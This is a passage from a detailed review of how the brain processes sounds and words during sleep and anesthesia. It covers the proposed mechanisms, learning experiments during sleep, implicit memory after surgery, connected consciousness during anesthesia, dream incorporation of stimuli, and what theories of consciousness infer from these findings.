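### Low noradrenaline

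Noradrenaline comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. These cells fire steadily in wakefulness, slowly in non-REM sleep and hardly at all in REM sleep. Acetylcholine falls in non-REM sleep but recovers in REM sleep. Low noradrenaline is therefore one of the few chemical conditions that both kinds of sleep share.

Hayat and others tested the role of the locus coeruleus in rats in 2020. When it happened to be more active before a sound, the rat was more likely to wake. The team then used light to control the cells. Slightly activating them before a sound made waking more likely, and briefly silencing them made it less likely. Drugs that reduced noradrenaline signaling also made waking less likely.

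This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the accounts, but the outcome was again waking. The experiment shows that noradrenaline helps a sound wake a sleeping rat, but not whether more noradrenaline would let the rat process the sound more fully without waking. Dexmedetomidine, which reduces noradrenaline release, fits the account in one respect: people on it stop responding to their surroundings but are easy to rouse.

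### Pyramidal cells that stop listening to feedback

Feedback signals could reach a cell and still be lost inside it before they affect its firing. Large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex have a long branch, the apical dendrite, that extends to the cortical surface. Much of the feedback from other areas arrives near the tip of this branch, while feedforward signals tend to arrive closer to the cell body. A signal at the tip has to travel the length of the branch to affect firing.

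In 2020 Suzuki and Larkum used light to excite the tips of these dendrites in mice. This made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake animals but not under any of three anesthetics, though the cells could still fire. Blocking certain receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine had the same effect as the anesthetics, and so did switching off the higher-order thalamus, the part that connects cortical areas with one another. The thalamus may therefore supply a signal that keeps cortical cells responsive to feedback, a role quite different from gating.

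This would explain how anesthesia could spare early responses in auditory cortex and remove later ones. The mice were anesthetized, so the explanation is only a suggestion for sleep. Hayat and colleagues mention it as a possible mechanism for other unconscious states. REM sleep is hard to explain this way. If acetylcholine keeps the dendrites connected, they should work in REM sleep, but the drop in alpha and beta was missing there too. Either something else disconnects the dendrites in REM sleep or the two findings concern different mechanisms.

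### Sleep that opens and closes every minute

The brain may also be more responsive to sounds at some moments than at others. In 2017 Lecci and colleagues found that spindle activity in mice and people rises and falls in a cycle of about 50 seconds, called infraslow because it is far slower than a slow wave. They played mice a noise that woke them about half the time. The mice tended to sleep through the noise when spindle activity was rising and to wake when spindle activity was falling. In people the cycle appeared only in N2 sleep.

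At the same level of spindle activity, how easily a sound wakes a sleeper depends on whether that activity is rising or falling. This suggests that some slower process drives both the spindles and the ease of waking, rather than spindles simply blocking sound. The locus coeruleus is an obvious candidate for driving both.

The infraslow cycle may not be the main influence on when spindles occur. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized temporal patterns drive human sleep spindle timing*, found that a spindle's timing depended mostly on how recently other spindles had occurred, and less on the infraslow cycle, the depth of sleep or the phase of the slow wave. This is compatible with a 50-second cycle in how easily sleepers wake, but it makes spindles a rough indicator of that cycle.

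### What each account predicts

The table shows that the accounts disagree most clearly about REM sleep. The entries for anesthesia are the least certain because anesthetic drugs differ so much.

| Account | N2 | N3 | REM sleep | Anesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamic gate | weak responses in primary auditory cortex, weakest during spindles | weak responses in primary auditory cortex | nearly normal responses | weak responses if the drug inhibits relay cells |
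| Slow waves stop signals from spreading | signals spread poorly around K-complexes and other slow waves | signals spread poorly most of the time | signals spread nearly normally | signals spread poorly under propofol, better under ketamine |
| Low noradrenaline | sounds rarely wake the sleeper | sounds rarely wake the sleeper | sounds rarely wake the sleeper | clearest effect with dexmedetomidine |
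| Reduced feedback | early responses survive, later ones weaken | the same | the same | the same |
| Disconnected dendrites | as for reduced feedback, if sleep resembles anesthesia | the same | feedback partly returns with acetylcholine | feedback fails under several drugs |
| Infraslow cycle | openness changes over about 50 seconds | little change in people | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

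The prediction that a thalamic gate closes to sound in N2 and N3 fits the evidence worst. In marmosets and rats, neurons in primary auditory cortex respond to sounds nearly as well in sleep as in wakefulness, and in people the loss is at most modest. Spindles may make responses less reliable, and they probably help people sleep through noise, but neither effect means that the gate is closed.

Slow waves best explain the difference between N2 and N3. They account for the absence of hand preparation around slow waves and for the greater loss of responses at later stages. They cannot be the whole explanation, because sleepers in REM sleep also fail to respond. Koroma and colleagues found that the brain suppresses meaningful speech around rapid eye movements, which suggests that REM sleep has its own way of limiting sounds.

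The reduced-feedback account correctly predicts responses in the most states. In both kinds of sleep and under propofol, early responses survive, later ones weaken, and most of the drop in alpha and beta power disappears. But this account has the least direct evidence, because nobody has measured the feedback itself in a sleeping person. The noradrenaline account has better causal evidence but explains only why the sound does not wake the sleeper. The two accounts are compatible, because noradrenaline could be one of the chemicals that feedback needs.

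Anesthesia probably disrupts sound processing more than sleep does, both in the cortex and below it. In Krom and colleagues' patients, propofol reduced the brain's ability to follow 40 clicks per second by more than half, compared with about a quarter in non-REM sleep. Propofol also inhibits relay cells in the mouse thalamus, and other anesthetics change how sound is encoded as early as the cochlear nucleus. A thalamic gate may therefore describe deep anesthesia better than the natural sleep it was meant to explain, though neurons in primary auditory cortex kept responding to words even under propofol.

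## What later memory tests reveal about processing during sleep and anesthesia

While brain recordings show what happens in the seconds after a sound, memory tests can detect longer-lasting effects. Experimenters play sounds or words to people who are asleep or undergoing surgery, then test whether this changes how they respond after waking. If it does, the brain must have registered the sounds or words and stored something about them, even if the person doesn't know they were played.

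The result depends on the kind of memory tested. Explicit memory is memory that people know they are using, as when they recognize a word. *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (Linassi, Obert and colleagues, 2021) describes implicit memory as a change in experience, thought or action that comes from a past event the person does not consciously recall. The recognition tests and story questions that sleepers failed in earlier experiments measured explicit memory. In word-stem completion, an implicit test, a patient who heard "pension" during surgery might later see "pen" and complete it with the first word that comes to mind, without being asked about the past. If patients choose "pension" more often after hearing it than they otherwise would, the word has probably left a trace.

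A patient who consciously remembered the word would also choose it more often. The process dissociation procedure separates the two kinds of memory by asking people to complete some stems with words they heard and others with words they did not hear. If R is the chance of consciously recalling a word and A is the chance that it comes to mind automatically, people should produce the played words at these rates:

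- When trying to use them: R + (1 − R) × A
- When trying to avoid them: (1 − R) × A

The difference between the rates is R. If patients produce 30% of the played words under both instructions, R is zero and A is 30%. If they produce only 20% of comparable unplayed words, the other 10 percentage points are implicit memory.

### Tones, smells and noise

Enthusiasm for teaching sleepers with recordings faded after controlled experiments in the 1950s. According to *Lack of frequency-tagged magnetic responses suggests statistical regularities remain undetected*, recall was associated with alpha activity shortly after an item played, which suggested the sleepers had been waking up. *Neural Dynamics of Associative Learning during Human Sleep* (2019) describes decades of mostly failed attempts to teach sleepers verbal information, and more recent successes with simpler kinds of learning.

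In 2012 Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people, one before the smell of shampoo or deodorant and another before the smell of rotten fish or carrion. Mild smells rarely wake people, and people inhale more after a pleasant smell than after an unpleasant one, even when asleep. On a third of the trials, the tone played without a smell. If the sleepers had learned nothing, they should have inhaled equally after both tones on these trials.

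The main analysis covered 20 people and excluded all data recorded after the first sign of arousal near a pairing. Their sniffs averaged 1.02 times the usual volume after the tone linked with pleasant smells and 0.94 times after the other tone (p < 0.01). The difference persisted the next morning, when the averages for all 28 volunteers were 0.96 and 0.89. Only six people had no arousal near any pairing. Their sniffs also differed (0.96 and 0.85), and they said they knew nothing of any tones or smells. Ten people who had not experienced the pairings inhaled about equally after both tones, so pitch alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

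Andrillon, Pressnitzer and colleagues (2017), in *Formation and suppression of acoustic memories during human sleep*, used white noise, which no listener could have known beforehand. Twenty volunteers had to detect when a stretch of noise contained a 0.2-second snippet that repeated every half second. Awake people get better at this when the same snippet returns in later trials. Each volunteer heard one set of five recurring snippets before sleep, another in non-REM sleep and a third in REM sleep. In the morning they were tested on all of these and on five new ones. The score was how much better they did on recurring snippets than on snippets that occurred in only one trial, so it should start near zero if they had learned nothing.

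Over the first three presentations in the morning, volunteers had a clear advantage with the snippets of noise they had heard in REM sleep (p = 0.006), nearly as large as with those they had heard before falling asleep. They had no advantage with the snippets from non-REM sleep. After eight presentations, they had learned even the new snippets but still not the ones from non-REM sleep. Hearing a snippet in non-REM sleep had apparently left a trace too, by making that snippet harder to learn.

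Andrillon and colleagues attribute this suppression to N3. During the night, the EEG aligned more consistently with recurring snippets than with one-off snippets in N2 and REM sleep, but not in N3. The morning test cannot separate the effects of N2 and N3, because the same snippets played in both. Volunteers who heard more trials in non-REM sleep performed worse in the morning, but this correlation appeared only after the researchers removed two outliers. An EEG measure of learning taken during the morning test supports their view better. Across all 20 people, it was lower in those who had heard a larger share of their non-REM trials in N3 (r = −0.53).

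Arzi and colleagues trained 27 new people, each in only one kind of sleep. The effect on sniffing lasted until morning after training in non-REM sleep but not in REM sleep, the reverse of the result with noise. The results may differ because linking a tone to a smell and learning a sound pattern rely on different processes. The morning comparison is also weak evidence about sleep stages, because it included only 13 people trained in non-REM sleep and 11 trained in REM sleep, some of whom had shown arousals.

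### How high a score must be to rule out luck

Experiments with words often use a forced choice, in which people must pick an answer even if they feel they are guessing. If n is the number of answers and p is the chance of guessing correctly, guessing produces n × p correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)). For example, if 15 people each assign 24 invented words to one of three categories, they give 360 answers, and guessing produces 120 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Researchers usually want a score about two standard deviations above the average, which here is about 138 correct answers.

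| | Average from guessing | Standard deviation | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 24 answers | 8 (33.3%) | 2.3 | 13 (54%) |
| Fifteen people, 360 answers | 120 (33.3%) | 8.9 | 138 (38.3%) |

Guessing alone would produce a score at least this high about 3% of the time in either row. A group can therefore show evidence of learning even when no single member does. The calculation assumes that each answer is an independent guess. If an invented word sounds like an animal to most people, their answers are not independent, and the group needs a higher score to show evidence of learning.

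### Invented words and their translations

In *Implicit Vocabulary Learning during Sleep Is Bound to Slow-Wave Peaks* (2019), Züst, Ruch and colleagues played word pairs such as "tofer" and "Haus" (German for "house") to 41 people in deep sleep during an afternoon nap. After the nap, volunteers imagined the object that each invented word referred to and guessed whether it was larger or smaller than a shoebox (Discover, *New Study Says We Can Prime Our Brains to Learn*). Random answers would be correct 50% of the time.

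*New learning during sleep*, a 2019 conference abstract by the same team (Ruch, Züst and colleagues), reports that overall accuracy exceeded chance. The margin was small, with 767 of 1,465 answers correct (52.4%). If each answer counts as a separate guess, this result passes only a one-sided test, because the standard in the table above would require about 770 correct answers.

The timing of the words mattered more. The team had predicted that learning would depend on the active peaks of slow waves, not the silent troughs. They counted how often the second word of each pair, such as the German "Haus" in "tofer–Haus", coincided with a peak or a trough.

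| Times the second word coincided | Correct answers, counting peaks | Correct answers, counting troughs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% of 465 | 54.2% of 452 |
| 1 | 50.3% of 612 | 54.7% of 622 |
| 2 | 58.3% of 295 | 46.4% of 317 |
| 3 or 4 | 61.3% of 93 | 47.3% of 74 |

With two or more peaks, volunteers answered 229 of 388 questions correctly (59%), a score they would be very unlikely to get by guessing. Choosing the cutoff of two after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the evidence, but the direction of the effect was predicted. Brain scans of some volunteers showed more activity in language areas and the hippocampus when they retrieved the associations. The scans took place during the later test, so they don't show that the hippocampus formed the associations during sleep.

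Schmidig, Ruch and Henke (2024) tested timing more directly in *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep*. An algorithm tracked the EEG and timed the words to play at troughs for 15 people and at peaks for another 15. The sleepers heard an average of about 24 word pairs, each played four times in a row, with an invented word in one ear and a German noun in the other. Twelve and 36 hours later, they guessed whether each invented word meant an animal, a tool or a place.

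Averaged over the two tests, the trough group scored 39.1% (p = 0.032) and the peak group scored about 33%, which is chance. The trough group's score equals about 141 correct answers out of 360, only three more than the example requires. The researchers made no firm prediction about which timing would work better, so a chance result in either group could have counted as a positive finding. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.06. The two groups' combined score was not significantly above chance.

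The trough group did slightly better at 36 hours (40.7%) than at 12 (37.4%), but the second test doesn't independently confirm the first. People in both groups chose the same category for a word on both tests 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The peak group showed no learning, so people seem to have repeated their earlier guesses. Two reviewers of Schmidig and colleagues' paper also pointed out in their published reviews that the first test could have affected the second.

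The experiments' results on timing conflict. In 2019, word pairs that coincided with several troughs did worst, but in 2024 only the trough group learned. Schmidig and colleagues suggest that the brain began to process the words in the trough and linked them during the next peak. This is possible because the words lasted about 540 milliseconds, slightly longer than a trough, and the 2019 effect concerned only the second word of a pair. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Until an experiment with a prediction fixed in advance confirms one of the two patterns, the evidence that people learn vocabulary in deep sleep is suggestive at best.

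Even a clear success would not show how deeply the words had been processed during sleep. A volunteer who heard "aryl" with "bird" has to connect the two words and know what a bird is to work out that "aryl" is an animal. The sleeping brain might store only a link between the two sounds, and the volunteer could supply the meaning when awake. A reviewer raised this objection, and the experiment had no control condition to rule it out.

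Koroma, Elbaz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Vocabulary Implicitly During Sleep Transfers With Cross-Modal Generalization Into Wakefulness*, played sleeping people Japanese words paired with sounds that illustrated their meaning, such as barking for "dog". After waking, 22 people could pick the matching pictures without being aware that they knew the words. The learning also helped with pictures they had never seen, but they may have linked the words to those pictures only after waking, since an awake person who connects a word with barking can easily choose a picture of a dog. A better test of meaning would measure differences that arise during sleep itself, such as whether sleepers learn an invented word more easily with two related translations than with two unrelated ones.

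### Words played during surgery

Linassi and colleagues pooled 61 studies of implicit memory after general anesthesia or deep sedation, with 3,906 patients in 119 groups. They found evidence of implicit memory in 43 groups, or 36%. The review counted each group as a whole as positive or negative, so the 36% is not the share of patients who formed memories. If no patient had formed memories and every study had used the usual 5% threshold, about six groups should have been positive by chance. Selective publication or loose criteria could account for some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

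Implicit memory appeared in 42 of 103 groups under general anesthesia but only 1 of 16 under deep sedation, in which patients breathed on their own and didn't respond to shaking. The review attributes this difference to the muscle relaxants that surgical teams usually give with general anesthesia, which can keep a patient still while only lightly anesthetized. About 94% of the general anesthesia groups received relaxants, and none of the deep sedation groups did. Stress hormones released during surgery may also strengthen memory, and many of the sedated patients were not having surgery.

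Sicker patients had about 3.5 times the odds of a positive result (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 10.3), perhaps because anesthesiologists give them lower doses. The odds were about a third as high in patients who had taken a benzodiazepine, a sedative that impairs memory, before general anesthesia as in those who had not. Because the groups came from different studies, other differences between them could be responsible. Still, the results raise the possibility that some of the memory traces came from patients who were briefly conscious.

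### Recorded suggestions and pain after surgery

Linassi and colleagues left out studies of therapeutic suggestions, in which a recording encourages the patient to feel safe and recover well. The best-known recent trial, reported in *Effect of therapeutic suggestions during general anaesthesia on postoperative pain* (Nowak, Zech and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 385 patients who had operations of one to three hours at five German hospitals. All the patients wore earphones. One group heard 20 minutes of music and positive suggestions, then 10 minutes of silence, in a repeating cycle. The other group's earphones played nothing.

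| First 24 hours after surgery | Recording (191 patients) | Silence (194 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed an opioid | 121 (63%) | 155 (80%) |
| Median dose, as morphine | 4.0 mg | 5.3 mg |

According to SPS's summary of the trial, both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002). About one in six patients avoided opioids they would otherwise have needed. *Touching the unconscious in the unconscious* (2024) reports that pain scores were 25% lower and that the researchers strictly controlled the depth of anesthesia. The trial is large and blinded, and its result is statistically much stronger than those of the vocabulary experiments.

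It is still weak evidence that the patients' brains processed the words, because the control group heard silence, and the music or the sound of a calm voice could have produced the whole effect. The earlier trials that Rosendahl, Koranyi and colleagues (2016) reviewed in *Efficacy of therapeutic suggestions under general anesthesia* compared suggestions with sounds such as white noise, which controls for hearing something but not for hearing music or a voice. To test whether the words matter, a trial would play the control group the same music and the same speaker reading the suggestions in a language the patients don't know.

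A lower pain score also doesn't show that the patients stored the words in the recording. The recording might have reduced the body's stress response during the operation, and with it the pain afterward, without leaving any memory of what the speaker said. To show that the patients had stored the words, the researchers would have needed to test memory for those words, as a word-completion test does when it checks whether a patient completes "pen" with "pension" after "pension" was played.

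### Memory and experience at the time

An implicit memory trace does not show that the person experienced nothing when it formed. Suppose one patient hears "pension" during a few minutes of light anesthesia, understands it and then forgets it, while another patient's brain stores the word without the patient experiencing it. Both may later complete "pen" as "pension" and deny having heard the word. The process dissociation procedure can't distinguish these cases, because it measures conscious recall at the time of the test.

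Schmidig and colleagues argue that learning in their experiment must have been unconscious because the words played during deep sleep. This assumes that people in deep sleep are unconscious, yet people report experiences after many awakenings from N3. The volunteers also rated, on a four-point scale, how strongly they felt they had heard each word during sleep. At the 12-hour test, the trough group's average rating was 2.41 for played words and 2.42 for new words. These ratings are good evidence that the volunteers did not consciously remember the words half a day later, but little evidence about whether they consciously heard the words as they played. Arzi and colleagues were more cautious and acknowledged that they could not rule out brief local awakenings.

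The absence of a memory trace is just as hard to interpret. In Andrillon and colleagues' experiment, the EEG showed learning during N2, but in the morning the volunteers had no advantage with the snippets played during non-REM sleep. The brain can evidently process a sound in detail without leaving anything that helps the person later. A missing trace also doesn't rule out an experience that the person has since forgotten.

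Many of the tests are also too small to detect weak memories. If sleepers in the forced-choice example had learned just enough to raise their true accuracy from 33.3% to 36%, a group of 15 people would reach the required 138 correct answers only about one time in five. About four in five such experiments would therefore find no significant effect despite the learning.

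## Whether the sleeper or patient experienced the stimulus

Researchers often cite studies of sleep and anesthesia as evidence that the brain can process meaning without the person experiencing anything of the stimulus. The argument has two premises:

1. On some occasion, the brain processed the meaning of a word.
2. On the same occasion, the person did not experience the word.

If both premises are true, processing a word's meaning does not require experiencing the word. One real case would be enough to show this, and the person could be having other experiences at the time. For example, a man might dream about a beach while his brain sorts "cat" as an animal. If the word makes no difference to the dream, he has processed its meaning without experiencing it.

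Both premises have to hold for the same word. A sleeper's brain might process only the few words that she briefly hears. A study that averaged over the whole night would then find that her brain processed meaning and that she heard almost nothing, even though she heard every word her brain processed.

### How researchers infer that the person heard nothing

Most studies measure the brain's response to the stimulus and infer that the person did not experience it, based on the sleep stage or on the person not responding or not remembering it.

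Sleep stage is a poor guide to experience because people report experiences after awakenings from every stage. Even a report of no experience may be mistaken. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* suggests that some people who report nothing had a minimal experience that the usual questions miss, such as a bare sense of presence or of time passing. But a bare sense of presence does not include hearing a word, so such findings weaken the claim that sleepers are unconscious more than the claim that they do not hear what the experimenter plays. Similarly, when Scheinin and colleagues woke sedated volunteers, most reported an experience, but very few described anything from the room.

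People who do not respond to a stimulus may have experienced it but been unable to move, and people who remember nothing may have experienced it and then forgotten. Forgetting is more likely the longer the delay before they are asked. Kouider and colleagues tested memory right after the nap. In *Comparing targeted memory reactivation during slow wave sleep and sleep stage 2*, the experimenters played sounds and syllables in the first hour of sleep and waited until morning to ask people which ones they had heard.

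Even a study that relies on all three signs can miss an experience, because all three can fail when the experience is brief. If someone wakes for one second, hears "cat" and falls back asleep, a scorer who labels 30 seconds at a time will still label that period as sleep. The person may not have had time to respond, and may remember nothing.

### How a few conscious moments can produce an average effect

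Suppose that a person is connected to the surroundings on a fraction *p* of the trials. The average effect of a word's meaning on the EEG is then:

average effect = p × (effect in connected trials) + (1 − p) × (effect in the other trials)

With invented values of p = 0.1, an effect of 5 microvolts in connected trials and no effect in the others, the average is 0.5 microvolts. Very different situations produce the same average:

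| Share of trials in which the person hears the word | Effect in those trials | Effect in the other trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 microvolts | 0 | 0.5 microvolts |
| 50% | 1 microvolt | 0 | 0.5 microvolts |
| 10% | 0.5 microvolts | 0.5 microvolts | 0.5 microvolts |

Only the last row describes processing without experience of the word.

With enough trials, even this small average becomes statistically clear. If the background EEG varies by 20 microvolts, the difference between two conditions with *n* trials each has a standard error of 20 × √(2/*n*). An effect of 0.5 microvolts is twice its standard error when *n* reaches 12,800. Ameen and colleagues exceeded that number, playing each kind of voice about 35,000 times across their 17 sleepers.

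Rare moments of hearing are less likely to produce a significant average effect in a smaller experiment. With 15 people and 50 trials per condition, the standard error is about 1 microvolt, so only an average effect of about 2 microvolts or more would be significant. To produce that average from 10% of the trials, the effect in those trials would have to be 20 microvolts, far larger than an ordinary N400. Rare moments of hearing are therefore an unlikely explanation for the N400 that Daltrozzo and colleagues found in sleep, unless chance exaggerated the effect, as it often does in small studies. Their sleepers would have had to hear about 40% of the sentences, assuming each sentence heard produced a waking-sized effect of 5 microvolts.

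The same reasoning applies to hand preparation. In Türker and colleagues' experiment, healthy people in N2 responded to about 3% more sounds than random movements would explain. If only 3% of trials were connected, preparation on those trials would have to be about 33 times the average. So connected trials can explain the average readiness potential only if sleepers hear many more words than they respond to. That may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that people occasionally wake up for a moment.

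The voltages alone don't show which row of the table is right. In the first row, mixing two kinds of trial raises the background variance of 400 by p × (1 − p) × 5², or 2.25. This raises the standard deviation from 20 to about 20.06, a difference nobody could detect in practice.

K-complexes are large enough to see on single trials, so researchers can separate the trials that contain one from the rest. *Temporally resolved analyses of aperiodic features track neural dynamics during sleep* reports that sounds in non-REM sleep evoked a negative peak on average. The peak was larger on trials with a K-complex, and trials without one had no clear average response. Another property of the EEG still changed after sounds on the trials without a K-complex, so the brain still responded to those sounds. *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States* similarly warns about averaging over different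 sleep stages.

For smaller responses, researchers need a separate sign of whether the person was connected. They could use the EEG recorded just before each word, as Türker and colleagues did to predict responses. Suppose this marker correctly classifies 67% of connected trials and 67% of disconnected trials, roughly that team's best result. If 10% of all trials are connected, the person still heard the word in about 5% of the trials classified as disconnected.

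| | Trials labeled connected | Trials labeled disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 5 microvolts in 10% of trials | 0.92 microvolts | 0.26 microvolts |
| Effect of 0.5 microvolts in every trial | 0.5 microvolts | 0.5 microvolts |

An effect that stayed the same size in both groups would be good evidence against the mixture. An effect that shrank would be harder to interpret, because a more wakelike brain might also process words better without the person hearing them. Electrodes inside the brain could help if a decoder could identify the word from a single trial, because researchers could then see whether most trials carry a little information about the word or a few carry a lot.

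### Patients who squeeze a hand during anesthesia

The isolated forearm technique tests for experience while it is happening. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call it the current gold standard for monitoring connected consciousness under anesthesia. To squeeze a hand on request, a patient has to hear, understand and act on the request.

Two large international studies used the technique shortly after the anesthesiologist put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe (intubation). *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) was the first, and *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022), by Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, studied younger patients. The details on pain and memory in the second column come from the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

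| | 2017 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 260 adults | 338 adults aged 18 to 40 |
| Responded | 12 (4.6%) | 37 (11%) |
| Responders who signaled pain | 5 of 12 | about half |
| Patients who remembered the command | none of the 253 interviewed | none |

In the 2022 study, 13% of women and 6% of men responded. Responses were less common when patients received anesthetic continuously before intubation, which makes sense because a single dose can begin to wear off before the tube is in place.

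A hand can also move for reasons unrelated to the request, so Lennertz and colleagues compared the command with a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense (p = 0.049). If a random movement is equally likely after either, about four of the 13 may have moved by chance. The comparison supports the technique but also suggests that the 11% includes some movements that were not responses to the command. A patient who squeezed after both statements may have been conscious but confused.

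The two studies found 49 responders, and none is known to have remembered the command, so the true rate of remembering is probably below 6%. Suppose a patient has an 11% chance of having heard the command. Learning that she does not remember it lowers this chance only to about 10.4%. Failing to remember a command given at this point in an operation is therefore very weak evidence that the patient did not hear it. One patient in the 2022 study did clearly recall the surgery, according to the University of Sydney.

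Depth-of-anesthesia monitors are not much better at showing whether a patient is disconnected. In the 2017 study, readings after intubation averaged 52 in responders and 43 in non-responders, and the two groups overlapped widely. Katlowitz and colleagues kept their patients between 45 and 60 on a similar scale, so the readings alone cannot show that those patients were disconnected. But most people with similar readings do not respond, and intubation is far more stimulating than lying still while a podcast plays.

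The technique is better at detecting experience than at ruling it out. A patient might hear the request but be too sedated to act, or forget it before moving. Using the technique during recordings like those of Katlowitz and colleagues, and analyzing the responsive periods separately, would still be a great improvement.

### Sounds that enter dreams

Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) gave lucid dreamers math problems and yes-or-no questions, and some answered in real time by moving their eyes or facial muscles. A person in REM sleep can therefore hear and understand speech while dreaming, but lucid dreamers may be more receptive to outside stimuli than other sleepers.

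In ordinary dreams, researchers have to look for traces of the stimulus in what people report on waking. Salvesen, Capriglia and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing dreams through sensory stimulation*, reviewed 51 publications on this subject. They distinguished three kinds of change:

- In direct incorporation, the stimulus appears more or less as it is, as when a flashing light becomes a light in the dream.
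- In indirect incorporation, it appears in a changed form, as when white noise becomes the sound of waves or the sight of the sea.
- In modulation, it changes a general feature of the dream, such as its mood or the number of characters.

Reported rates at which stimuli enter dreams range from zero to about 80%. In a 1958 experiment, traces of a pure tone appeared in 9% of dreams, a light in 23% and a spray of cold water in 42%. Meaningful sounds seem to enter dreams more often than tones. When experimenters played sets of words on a common theme, 8 of 18 reports from REM sleep and 2 of 12 from N2 sleep contained something related to the theme.

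Such cases don't fit neatly into either connected or disconnected experience. Suppose white noise causes a sleeper to hear waves, which sound rather like it. An awake person who mistakes rain for applause still hears the rain, so it seems reasonable to say that the sleeper heard the noise and misidentified it. Her case would then not meet the second premise. If she instead sees the sea but hears nothing, her brain has processed the sound far enough to find something related to it, but she has not experienced the sound itself. In the same way, a dream that matches the theme of a spoken word without containing the word could be evidence for the dissociation.

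A dream that matches a stimulus may not have been caused by it, since people also dream of streets and music when no related sound is played. In one experiment, themes of travel and streets were much more common after traffic noise (about 24%) than without it (about 4%). In another, music featured in 4 of 24 dreams when music had been playing and in 4 of 14 when it had not. Salvesen and colleagues scored the studies' methods at 13 out of 25 on average. The average sample was about 17 people, and around 30% of the studies reported no statistical analysis. Salvesen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should reconsider describing dreams as "disconnected," because a fair number of stimuli reach awareness.

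A more careful experiment gives reason for caution about the high rates. In *Investigating the transfer of physical stimuli to the dreamed body*, Peters, Poehlmann and colleagues (2026) stimulated the muscles, the sense of balance or the skin of 24 people in REM sleep. Each kind of stimulation had a matching sham condition, and raters did not know which condition a dream came from. Dreams often contained movement, balance and touch, but not reliably more often after real stimulation than after sham. Participants knew the study's aim, so expectation may have shaped their dreams in both conditions. There were 120 reports, about 20 per condition, so comparing one kind of stimulation with its sham would usually detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. The experiment also did not use sounds. It shows that a rate without a sham condition can be misleading, but not that stimuli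 never enter dreams.

An older experiment in the review makes it harder to treat responses as a sign of experience. Burton and colleagues asked people to inhale deeply whenever they heard a tone during sleep. People responded on 50% of trials in which the tone entered a dream, and on 79% of trials in which they dreamed but the tone did not appear in the dream. They responded about as often when they reported no dream. Either many of them heard the tone, responded and soon forgot it, or they could respond without experiencing it.

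### What theories of consciousness infer from the same responses

Some researchers use a theory of consciousness to try to settle whether the second premise is true. If a theory specifies which brain activity produces experience, they can check whether a word evoked that activity. The leading theories differ on which activity that is.

Global workspace theory holds that a person experiences information when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it for the brain. Its supporters link the broadcast to activity across frontal and parietal cortex, and often to the P300. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that experience arises when higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones, even if the information never reaches the systems needed to report it.

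Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies experience with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Higher-order theories, which David Rosenthal and Hakwan Lau defend in different versions, hold that a person experiences a word only if the brain also represents itself as perceiving it.

| Theory | Response in auditory cortex | N400 | Missing P300 | Prepared movement |
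|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | possible without experience | possible without experience | evidence against experience | possible without experience, at least in a practiced task |
| Recurrent processing | possible without experience if signals only travel forward | may indicate experience if it depends on feedback | little evidence either way | possible without experience if signals only travel forward |
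| Integrated information | little evidence by itself | little evidence by itself | little evidence by itself | little evidence by itself |
| Higher-order | possible without experience | possible without experience | weak evidence against experience | possible without experience |

The strongest case that sleepers do not hear the words comes from global workspace theory. Sleepers sort some words and show an N400 to others, but the P300 and the widespread late activity are missing in N2. The theory predicts this combination for unconscious processing. This argument assumes that the P300 is a sign of experience, but Michael Pitts and colleagues have found that awake people can clearly see a stimulus without producing a P300 if they do not have to report it. The missing wave may therefore mean that the person did nothing with the stimulus. In Nourski and colleagues' study, lightly sedated patients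 who could still respond had also lost most of the neural response to broken patterns.

Hayat and colleagues found that early responses survive sleep while indirect signs of feedback weaken, which fits recurrent processing theory. But the theory makes the slow effects in sleep hard to interpret. A rapid sweep of signals from ear to motor cortex might involve no feedback, but hand preparation that starts three seconds after a word is too slow to be such a sweep. If something like recurrent activity keeps the word available for those three seconds, a supporter of the theory has some reason to suspect that the sleeper experiences the word.

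According to integrated information theory, a brain wave is little evidence of experience unless we know whether the activity belongs to the system that has the experience. Supporters of the theory use the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse to judge whether a person is likely to be conscious. This measure can't establish whether a dreaming person hears a particular word, because the word could be processed in a part of the brain outside the integrated system or could alter the dream.

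Many higher-order theorists locate self-monitoring in the prefrontal cortex, so they can cite its weaker activity during sleep as evidence that the sleeper didn't experience the stimulus. But people have vivid dreams in REM sleep, when parts of the prefrontal cortex are also less active. If the remaining activity is enough for someone to experience a dream, it might also be enough for them to experience a spoken word.

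Each of these arguments can be reasonable for someone who already accepts the theory, but none is independent evidence for it. If researchers conclude from the missing P300 that sleepers do not hear words, they cannot then use the sleepers as evidence that experience requires a P300.

### Doubts about unconscious meaning in awake people

It would be easier to believe that sleepers process stimuli without experiencing them if this were well established in awake people. Dehaene and colleagues reported some of the best-known evidence in 1998. Volunteers pressed a button with one hand if a number was larger than five and with the other if it was smaller. Before each number, another flashed for 43 milliseconds, hidden by a jumble of letters before and after it. Volunteers could not report the hidden number, but it still began to activate the motor cortex for the hand they would have used to respond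 to it.

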